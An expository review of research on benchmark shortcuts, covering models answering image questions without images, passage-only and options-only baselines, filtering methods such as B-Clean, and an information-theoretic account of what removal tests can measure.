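Asadi and colleagues use the word *mirage* for an answer that describes a missing image without expressing doubt. They wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories and sent them to models without the pictures. Every model they tested described non-existent details more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing slide as kidney, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas number plate. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

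They then tested four models on six image and video benchmarks with and without the visual input, and computed a "mirage score" for each pair of model and benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models retained 70–80% of their accuracy. Stored knowledge and cues in the questions probably contribute, and memorised items may too. Gemini-3-Pro did better on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something specific to those benchmarks.

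A second experiment is closer to the classic evidence-removed test. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every large vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The remaining explanations are label cues and patterns in which findings are common. The result undermines ReXVQA as a test of visual skill, but the comparison with radiologists is uneven, since they hadn't studied 100,000 of its questions. The result also doesn't show that the larger models ignore X-rays when they have them.

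In a third experiment, GPT-5.1 answered questions without images under two prompts: the normal one, which still referred to an image, and one that added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, accuracy was higher with the normal prompt in 23 subjects and with the guessing prompt in 5.

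Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns when it behaves as if an image were there, but not when it is guessing. If so, benchmark makers who ask a model to guess will underestimate how many of their questions can be answered without the image. But the comparison involved only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a reason and told the model to use its own knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that the normal prompt is closer to the format in which the model learned to answer such questions.

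In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for different mechanisms inside two open models. They propose that some answers come directly from textual biases, while others come from a "spurious image", a false visual representation formed inside the model. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could distinguish "mirage-like" responses from others, most clearly on radiology questions.

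They labelled a response to an image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. However, a model that did use the image would get the same label if the image showed what the model would have described without it, such as an ordinary chest X-ray. They acknowledge that their two mechanisms are still a hypothesis.

### A retained share that ignores chance

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses, which matters most for questions with few options. Random guessing gets about 50% on yes/no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of about 50/70, or 71%. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes/no questions in the version that Asadi and colleagues used.

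Subtracting the chance level c from both accuracies gives a fairer ratio:

above-chance share retained = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Random guessing now scores zero. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) report a random-guessing score of 22.0% for *MicroVQA*, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. Asadi and colleagues say its questions have five options, which would make chance 20%, so some questions must have fewer. They give five options for MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, and four for MMMU-Pro. They also report how many questions each model solved without images, so both ratios can be calculated.

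| Benchmark and chance level | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Above-chance share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, 22% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 55 |
| MicroVQA, 22% | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
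| MMMU-Pro, 25% | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

Without the images, the models still do far better than guessing, so a weaker form of the main finding still holds. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. That would require every mirage score to be above 50%, but two of Gemini-3-Pro's scores here are just below that. The counts may come from a separate run.

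### Filtering out the questions solved without images

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, to make existing benchmarks fairer. The experimenter first tests each candidate model without images and deletes every question that at least one of them got right. All the models are then tested with images on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to delete, but Asadi and colleagues didn't use it for their results.

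The filter also deletes lucky hits. Three independent guessers with five options each would remove

1 − (4/5)³ = 49%

of the questions without knowing anything. With MicroVQA's chance level of 22%, the figure is about 53%. The real models removed 77%, so luck can't account for everything, but it matters a great deal. By the same simple model of guessing as for other multiple-choice scores, about 165 of the 456 questions that GPT-5.1 solved without images would be luck.

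Only 240 of MicroVQA's questions remained. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on these, Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 63.5% to 22.1%, and Gemini-3-Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. These drops alone don't show that the models can barely see.

The filter appears to have deleted many questions that GPT-5.1 needed the image to answer. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly. Only 37 of those were among the 240 that remained, so the filter had deleted about 604 of them. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered just 456 correctly, so it got at least 148 of the deleted questions wrong without the image and right with it. A test of vision should keep these questions, but the filter deleted them because one of the two Gemini models happened to choose the right option. Some of the 148 will be luck too, but they are four times as many as the 37 that remained.

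GPT-5.1's 15.4% is also about two standard errors below chance. This is possible because GPT-5.1 got every one of the remaining questions wrong without the image, so the usual baseline of 20% or 22% no longer applies. If it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero. If it repeated half of them and picked at random from the other four options for the rest, it would score 12.5%.

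MicroVQA's question-writing process probably lowers the score further. GPT-4o answered 93% of an early version correctly without the images, often because it could rule out the wrong options from general biology. Burgess and colleagues then had language models rewrite each question to block the shortcuts a model had used to answer it, repeating this while the model still answered correctly. The wrong options in the final version are therefore unusually likely to mislead language models, and the filter keeps the questions on which all three models chose them. The filter would also tend to keep any question with a wrong answer key.

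Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are relative to the models used and shouldn't serve as absolute measures. They put more weight on the rankings, which changed on two of the three benchmarks. But the models that swapped places were only 1.1 points apart on the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on the 514 left in MedXpertQA-MM. Each score has a standard error of just over 2 points.

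A filter could avoid much of this by asking each question several times and reordering the options each time. A model guessing at random would pick the right answer from five options three times in a row only 0.8% of the time.

### Low scores and empty replies

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images and their original questions from 21 public benchmarks, and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four harder questions for each image. Six open models with 4 to 11 billion parameters answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5–9% without them. That is a mirage score of 10–15%, compared with the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues found. On the harder questions, the models scored 1–10% without images.

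Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Singla and colleagues had a language model compare each free-text answer with the correct one, so there was little to gain from guessing. Many of their images are charts, documents and scenes whose details nobody could know in advance. Their models were also much smaller and had less stored knowledge, and they left out the larger commercial models to save money.

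The paper also doesn't report refusals separately, so some of the 91–95% counted as failures may be sensible requests for the image. Its conclusion that text alone can't answer these questions is reasonable for the six models, but a larger model might do better.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five commercial and open models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without images. They sorted the replies given without images into answers, refusals and empty outputs. The figures are averages over the five models for six of the benchmarks, and the accuracies cover only questions with a non-empty reply in both conditions.

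| Benchmark | Format | Answered without image (%) | Declined (%) | Empty (%) | Accuracy without image (%) | Accuracy with image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | Mostly open | 33 | 49 | 18 | 9 | 84 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | Mostly open | 39 | 43 | 19 | 12 | 89 |
| InfographicVQA | Open | 61 | 23 | 16 | 34 | 88 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | Multiple choice | 75 | 13 | 12 | 61 | 74 |
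| MedXpertQA-MM (medical) | Multiple choice | 80 | 3 | 17 | 41 | 43 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Multiple choice | 86 | 0 | 14 | 57 | 60 |

The top rows resemble the results of Singla and colleagues and the bottom rows those of Asadi and colleagues, so the two studies probably disagree mainly because they used different kinds of question. Refusals complicate the comparison because models declined nearly half of the TextVQA questions and almost none of the MicroVQA ones. Part of the difference in accuracy may arise because models are more likely to answer when given a list of options, although the options also provide clues.

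GPT-5.5 is an extreme case. It returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without the image and for 38.4% with it. Ahmed and colleagues had capped its output at 128 tokens, which it may have used up on hidden reasoning before writing an answer.

Counting empty replies as errors would make GPT-5.5 look heavily dependent on images. Even if it were right 80% of the time whenever it replied, with or without an image, it would score 49% with images and 17% without. Ahmed and colleagues therefore excluded empty replies from their accuracy comparison, but that left only 805 of the 4,751 questions for GPT-5.5, and those are unlikely to be typical.

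They also compared the B-Clean rule with random guessing. At least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while at least one of five random guessers would be expected to do so on 69.9%. For yes/no questions, the figures were 86.2% for the models and 96.9% for guessing.

The shortfall on multiple choice comes from MMMU-Pro, where the models averaged only 10% even with images. Asadi and colleagues' models scored 68–81% on that benchmark, so the short output limit or the strict answer matching probably caused the low average. Without MMMU-Pro, the models solved about 70%, compared with about 68% for guessers. Either way, we learn very little from the share of questions the rule flags when there are options to guess from. For other open questions, where a blind guess almost never works, the rule flagged 17.5%.

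### Training models to decline

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to make unsupported answers more common. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with their correct images, and its rate of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. Using a blank or wrong image is a different intervention from leaving the image out. In the fact-checking experiment, ordinary fine-tuning also cut Llama's immediate sensitivity from 44% to 11%. Ahmed and colleagues point out that training on complete items never shows a model what to do when the evidence is missing, so nothing discourages it from answering anyway.

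Their remedy resembles REAL. The model first learns to match questions with the right images in a separate training stage. It then sees each training question with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind, and learns to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

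Teaching the model to refuse worked much less well when the training data included no wrong or blank images. Ahmed and colleagues trained it to decline unanswerable questions about valid images, but it still gave unsupported answers 77% of the time when the image was wrong or blank.

A drawback of this training is that models sometimes refuse to answer even when given the correct image. In four runs of the same model, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, it reached 44%, and accuracy with the correct images fell from 53% to 36%. A model trained this way may score close to zero on an evidence-removed test even if the questions contain many cues, so a benchmark maker looking for leaks would do better to test a model without this training.

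## Removing the question: what passages and answer options give away

A query-removed test measures how well a model can predict the answer from the evidence without the question. Suppose a news story describes a mayor opening a bridge, quotes an engineer on its design and ends with the mayor's speech. The mayor will be the answer to many questions about the story, so a model could guess "the mayor" without seeing the question. If the story named only one person, that person would be the answer to nearly every "who" question. An answer's position can also give it away. If question writers tend to ask about the opening sentence, a model can learn to pick the first name in the story.

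How much a passage can reveal depends partly on how many questions it comes with. Let p(a | P) be the share of questions about passage P that have the answer a. If every passage has the same number of questions, then

best passage-only accuracy = average over passages of the largest p(a | P)

When a passage has five questions with five different answers, a model that sees only the passage has an expected score of at most 20%. For SNLI's premises, which each appear with all three labels, the limit is 33%. With one question per passage there is no such limit, and the score depends on how predictable the question writers were.

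### Five reading comprehension data sets

Kaushik and Lipton tested both removals on five data sets. They scrambled one input instead of deleting it, and trained models on the scrambled data. For the passage-only test, they kept each passage and its answer but assigned a random question. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words. Where the answer had to be chosen from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among the random words, so the "question-only" input still contained the candidates.

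In bAbI, a program generates the stories from templates, with a vocabulary of only 150 words. The accuracies on its twenty tasks, in per cent, were:

| Task | Full input | Passage only | Question only | Task | Full input | Passage only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 53 | 18 | 11 | 94 | 71 | 17 |
| 2 | 100 | 86 | 17 | 12 | 100 | 74 | 15 |
| 3 | 39 | 60 | 22 | 13 | 94 | 94 | 18 |
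| 4 | 100 | 59 | 22 | 14 | 96 | 50 | 18 |
| 5 | 99 | 31 | 34 | 15 | 100 | 64 | 34 |
| 6 | 100 | 48 | 50 | 16 | 48 | 47 | 26 |
| 7 | 94 | 85 | 48 | 17 | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 8 | 97 | 79 | 34 | 18 | 93 | 53 | 91 |
| 9 | 99 | 63 | 64 | 19 | 30 | 21 | 10 |
| 10 | 98 | 47 | 44 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Kaushik and Lipton count 14 tasks on which the passage-only model scored above 50%, including task 14, where its score rounds to 50%. The passage-only model beat the question-only model on 15 of the 20 tasks. A story built from templates mentions few people, places and objects, so there are few possible answers.

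These tasks have no reported most-frequent-label baseline, so some of the scores are hard to judge. Task 18 asks yes/no questions about whether one object fits inside another, so a score of 53% from the passage alone may be little better than guessing. The score from the question alone is much higher, at 91%, probably because the same few objects keep the same relative sizes from story to story.

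Kaushik and Lipton also say that passage-only models match the full model on tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20. On tasks 13 and 20, the passage clearly gives away the answer, since accuracy is 94% and 100% without the question. On task 16, both models scored under 50%, so the full model may have failed to learn the task. On task 3, the full model scored 21 points lower than the passage-only one. A well-trained model can always ignore the question, so this gap reflects a problem in training.

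The other four data sets use text that people wrote. In the Children's Book Test (CBT), a model reads 20 sentences and picks the missing word in the 21st from ten candidates. In CNN, a name is missing from a summary of a news article. In Who-did-What, a person's name is missing from the first sentence of one article, and the model is given another article about the same events. Crowd workers wrote the questions in SQuAD, and the model marks the answer in a paragraph. Kaushik and Lipton used three kinds of neural network, so only rows with the same network are directly comparable.

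| Data set | Network | Full input (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, named entities | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| CBT, common nouns | Memory network | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| CBT, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| CBT, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CBT, named entities | Gated attention reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
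| CBT, common nouns | Gated attention reader | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | Gated attention reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What, strict | Gated attention reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Who-did-What, relaxed | Gated attention reader | 69.1 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| SQuAD, exact match | QANet | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| SQuAD, F1 | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

They conclude that SQuAD and CNN are better constructed than the rest. That seems right for SQuAD, although the 0.6% partly reflects how the model was tested. It had to find its answer among random words and the answers to other questions, whereas a large language model could write one from memory.

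CNN looks easier to answer without the question once we allow for chance. Its passages contain 26 entities on average, so guessing would score about 4%, compared with about 29% on Who-did-What. Under the same simple model of guessing used for other multiple-choice scores, the passage alone is enough to answer about 36% of CNN's questions and 33% of those in the strict version of Who-did-What. Adding the question, however, helps far more on CNN.

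The effect of keeping only CBT's last sentence depends on the type of word being predicted. Kaushik and Lipton gave another version of the memory network either all 20 sentences or only the last one. With only the last, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 22.8% on named entities and from 34.1% to 37.9% on prepositions, but fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on verbs and from 31.6% to 24.8% on common nouns. The abstract of the published version nonetheless concludes that "only the last is needed" for accurate prediction.

 

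The result shows only that a weak network gained little from the first 19 sentences. With the whole passage, that network scored just 22.6% on named entities, while the gated attention reader reached 74.9%. In their discussion, Kaushik and Lipton limit the claim to "some models".

### Why the two tests rank the data sets differently

Among the data sets that Kaushik and Lipton tested with the gated attention reader, CBT's common nouns are the easiest to guess from the question alone and the hardest to guess from the passage alone. The question is a whole sentence with a gap, so grammar and familiar phrases rule out most of the ten candidates. The passage is the preceding 20 sentences, which contain many nouns but little to indicate which one fills the gap.

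Who-did-What shows the opposite pattern. A news story names few people, and one or two of them are usually central. The dataset excludes questions that a model could answer by always picking the first or most frequent name, but the passage-only model still reached 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset replaces every name with a code to prevent this, which would explain its low question-only score, but a code that appears often in an article still stands out.

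We can therefore infer little about one test from a low score on the other, and Kaushik and Lipton recommend reporting both. They also point out that many papers credited their gains to better matching of questions with passages. Without a passage-only baseline, nobody could tell whether a new model had instead become better at guessing from the passage alone.

### Answer options without a question

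Researchers have also hidden the question and kept an image, or hidden the problem and kept a solution for a reward model to score. But most such tests on large language models hide a multiple-choice question and keep its answer options.

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues gave four open models (Llama-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, with 5 to 25 solved examples in each prompt. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most frequent label. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama-2 on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model can pick up the difference in style between them without knowing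 what the text was about.

They then tested three possible explanations, starting with memorisation. They asked the models for the correct letter with no options, with four blank options, and with the correct answer repeated four times. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models barely beat the baseline in a single case. However, a model that remembered the text of the answer but not its letter would also fail these tests.

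To find out whether models compare the options with each other, they showed each option separately and asked whether it was correct. They converted the verdicts into a score for each item:

- 1/m if the model accepted m options, including the correct one
- 0 if it accepted only wrong options
- 1/4 if it accepted none, as for a random guess

On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four together, so they gained something from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, possibly because four long endings were too much text for them.

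The third explanation was that models work out the missing question. Each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the plain choices-only prompt, and in 11 of 12 cases the model's own question helped more than a random one from the test. The researchers also read 50 of Llama-2's correct responses on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question Llama-2 had written, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. When Llama-2 chose a wrong option, none of its questions meant the same as the original. Most of these mistakes happened because it wrote a reasonable question that had a different answer.

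### What reasoning models do with the options

Balepur and colleagues repeated the test in an October 2025 study, revised in 2026, with 12 newer models and 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without writing out its reasoning first. Reasoning improved accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when the models saw the question (27 according to the paper's introduction), but in only 15 of 36 when they saw just the options. GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC is therefore a high score for an options-only test, where reasoning often doesn't help. Allowing GPT-5 Mini to reason more made its answers much longer but only slightly more accurate.

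A study of Ukrainian exams for judges found something similar. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step. This raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% when it saw the question. Without the question, its accuracy went from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

To see how models choose answers, Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) from ARC items with the questions removed. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, and led to both right and wrong answers.

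| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Living things "need energy to survive", so that option is true |
| Eliminating an option | Spiders eat insects, so an option where they eat grass is wrong |
| Finding a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

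They regard only the last of these as clearly problematic, since the others use either the skills that the test is meant to measure or skills that go beyond them. On ARC, traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

A pattern is hard to distinguish from a shallow cue, though. One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, which Balepur and colleagues call a shallow cue. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle, which was wrong. Singling out one option because the other three are non-renewable resources works in much the same way.

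Among traces that guessed the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures on ARC, and in 77% of successes and 13% of failures on MMLU. These percentages exclude traces that didn't guess a question, so they aren't shares of all successes or failures.

Some of the gap is also to be expected. A strong model that correctly infers an easy science question will usually answer it correctly too, so matches rarely lead to wrong answers. And a model that first picked the right option for some other reason, then made up a question to fit it, would often produce a question similar to the original. The 2024 experiment with random questions is better evidence that the inferred question matters, because it changed the question and measured the effect on the answer.

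### How much the traces can show

A reasoning trace may not describe how the model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. First, when models reasoned, they mostly kept the answer they had given without reasoning. Second, in more than 90% of cases, GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option from its trace. Third, the researchers edited 42 ARC items by duplicating the correct option, adding a synonym for it, making it false or inserting nonsense, and each model either changed its answer or mentioned the edit.

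These checks rule out traces unrelated to the answer, but not justifications written after the choice, which would also make the chosen option easy to identify. The edits were also conspicuous, and a model could respond to a subtler cue, such as the typical length of correct options, without that cue ever appearing in its trace. Balepur and colleagues call the traces "soft evidence" and say they can't rule out leaked test items.

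### Is it a flaw?

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, blame the multiple-choice format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of its test items. The last column estimates the share of items the model could answer without guessing.

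| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options only, after training (%) | Share above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options, no image | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

Training matters here, as it did for hypothesis-only tests. The same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted without training. GoldenSwag was meant to fix HellaSwag. Prompted models do worse on it when given only the options, but the trained model scored higher on it than on HellaSwag (87%).

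Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not use these cues when it has the question. They propose removing the options, letting the model write an answer, and having a second model compare it with the correct one. On a set of mathematics problems, these grades agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the answers, while multiple-choice scores agreed poorly and were mostly too high.

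Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, put more of the blame on how models take the test. They compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. If a model gets a share F of the questions right in free text and guesses among k options on the rest, it should score F + (1 − F)/k on the multiple-choice version. They call any excess over this *exploitation*:

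E = A − [F + (1 − F)/k]

where A is the actual multiple-choice accuracy. A model with 60% in free text should get 70% with four options, so a score of 82% means an exploitation of 12 points. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text results. When models reasoned first and saw the options only afterwards, multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance.

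"Exploitation" is a harsh word for some uses of the answer options. A model that calculates 41.8 when the options include 41.6 but not 41.8 may correct an arithmetic slip. This raises its score above what it would get without the options, but it still has to understand the question.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 commonsense questions to expose dependence on choices-only shortcuts. They found no sign of it in 12 older models that had both the question and the options.

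These findings are compatible. Options can contain strong cues, models can gain from seeing options, and a model can still choose sensibly when the question is missing. The concern for a benchmark is whether models get credit for questions they couldn't otherwise answer. A model could get credit for a question it doesn't understand by picking the odd one out. But if it works out the missing question and answers that, it would probably have answered the original too, so its success without the question inflates its normal score very little.

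### An audit that looks for the inferred question

*BenchMarker* uses this distinction to detect shortcuts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer an item from its options alone and guess the question. The toolkit flags a shortcut only if the models pick the right option but their guess doesn't match the real question. An audit with the toolkit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. Models answered 83% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from the options alone, but the toolkit flagged only 6% as having shortcuts. It flagged 12% of MMLU and 31% of HellaSwag.

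The 6% is easy to misread because BenchMarker's rule relies on the stated reasoning of three strong models, so an item can pass even if a weaker model could guess the answer from its wording. Raman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a decision tree, a very simple classifier, got almost 80% on TruthfulQA without the questions. A decision tree can't infer the missing question, so the options must contain superficial cues.

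A model may also reproduce the question from memory. BenchMarker found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. If a model recognised the options and recalled the question, the rule would count the perfect match as inference. The toolkit checks for online copies, but treats them as a separate flaw.

The check on the toolkit's accuracy is also limited, because the human judges only decided whether the guessed question matched the original and didn't look for cues in the options. GPT-5 agreed with them on 82% of 271 items, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut".

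Shortcuts had little effect on the results of ordinary tests. Averaged over the benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on items with flagged shortcuts and 77% on the rest, and removing the flagged items left the models' ranking unchanged. Removing items with several writing errors, such as unclear questions or implausible wrong options, changed the ranking.

### Familiar options and favourite letters

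Some cues don't require any reasoning about the options. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested whether correct answers are more common in text than wrong ones. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a guesser might choose Paris because people write about it more. For each item, they searched for the five passages closest to all the options combined, assigned each passage to the option it resembled most, and picked the option with the most passages.

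With Wikipedia as the source, this method beat guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 points on four question sets whose wrong options were written or chosen by people. The 9-point gain was on SciQ, a set of school science questions, and is too large to be chance. The 0.9-point gain could be chance, because it was measured on 319 items, where the standard error is about 2.6 points. A broader collection of web text showed no consistent advantage.

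The results also varied when language models wrote the wrong options. On SciQ, the correct answer stood out even more when Qwen models wrote them, with gains of 13 to 14 points, but picking the most common option did worse than guessing when Gemma and GPT-OSS wrote them. Frequency in text also differs from familiarity to people. When 106 participants judged which option most people would recognise, they tended, if anything, to choose the less frequent ones. Zotos and colleagues didn't test whether language models use frequency to answer, so it remains a possible cue.

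An even simpler baseline is to pick the option that was most often correct in the training data. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports that this rule scored 28.1% on a set of medical questions, compared with 25.0% for chance.

Models also have favourite letters. In Ovcharov's exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time when it saw only the options. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculates what a model's habit would earn by itself:

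score from habit = sum over positions of (share of the model's answers there × share of correct answers there)

A was the correct answer for 29% of the items, so Llama's tendency to choose A would score 28.7% by itself. Llama scored 29.2%, which looks better than chance but shows almost no use of the options. GPT-5.6 spread its answers evenly, a pattern that would score 25.0% by itself, and it scored 51.5%.

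### Filtering for one model

That 51.5% came from items that had already passed a filter. Ovcharov started with 11,990 questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer each one eight times from the options alone, in random orders. He discarded the questions it got right at least five times. A random guesser would get that many right on only 2.7% of items. Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 items left, but GPT-5.6 still answered half of them correctly without the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

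The likely reason is that stronger models know more law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. Two of its options are "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions", and only the first phrase appears in Ukraine's civil code. A model that knows the code can choose that option without seeing the question.

The questions and answers had been public since July 2024, so the models might also have memorized them. To test this, Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, since its wording can't be worked out from the law. Gemini reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it did no better on those items when answering from the options alone.

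Replacing the wrong options with correct answers from other questions also failed to produce a neutral test. In Ovcharov's experiment, this lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is well below chance, so the options still carried a cue, which now pointed away from the right answer.

A different format did work. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the question lists several statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% on these items with the question and 22.8% without it. The options contain nothing for a model to recognise, but the format only suits questions that ask which statements in a list are true.

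## Comparing the two tests: unique, shared and joint information

On task 9 of bAbI, Kaushik and Lipton's model scored 63% from the story alone, 64% from the question alone and 99% with both. These scores don't show whether the two inputs contribute different information. The story and the question might reveal the same answers or different ones. Some answers might also depend on comparing the two, so that neither input helps by itself. Information theory has a separate quantity for each possibility, and a little algebra shows that the two removal tests can't always distinguish them.

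### Information in bits

Suppose a label is equally likely to be entailment, neutral or contradiction. Its uncertainty, or *entropy* H(Y), is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If 80% of hypotheses containing the word "nobody" are contradictions and 10% have each of the other two labels, then seeing the word reduces the uncertainty to 0.92 bits, a reduction of 0.66 bits.

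The *mutual information* between a label Y and an input X is the average reduction in uncertainty over all items:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are statistically independent.

Accuracy can miss information that this measure picks up. Suppose a ticket is valid only if both of its boxes are ticked, and each box is independently ticked half the time. The evidence shows one box and the query shows the other. Three quarters of tickets are invalid, so always answering "invalid" scores 75%. Someone who sees only one box knows the ticket is invalid if that box is unticked, but has an even chance of being right if it is ticked. Their best accuracy is still 75%, although the box supplies 0.31 bits of information about validity on average. When labels are uneven, a residual accuracy at the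 most-frequent-label baseline therefore doesn't prove that the remaining input is uninformative.

### Four parts of the information

*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two inputs give about a label. For evidence E and query Q, the parts are:

- R, the shared information, which either input provides
- U_E, the unique information that only the evidence provides
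- U_Q, the unique information that only the query provides
- S, the joint information, which appears only when both inputs are present

The technical terms for R and S are redundancy and synergy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain them using two written letters. If both letters contain the same plain message, the information is shared. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is joint, because neither letter conveys the message alone.

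A predictor with only the query can use R and U_Q. One with only the evidence can use R and U_E. Subtracting each from the total gives the loss from each removal:

| What the experimenter measures | Mutual information | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | I(Y; E, Q) | R + U_E + U_Q + S |
| What remains without the evidence | I(Y; Q) | R + U_Q |
| What remains without the query | I(Y; E) | R + U_E |
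| Drop from removing the evidence | I(Y; E \| Q) | U_E + S |
| Drop from removing the query | I(Y; Q \| E) | U_Q + S |

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses the same identities for images and text. These identities show why the drop after removing an image doesn't measure what the image provides by itself. The drop includes joint information, which also needs the question, and leaves out shared information, which the question can still supply.

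The joint part S appears in both drops, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. If removing the evidence loses more information than removing the query, then U_E is larger than U_Q. We can't tell from this comparison how large either one is, or how much information is shared or joint.

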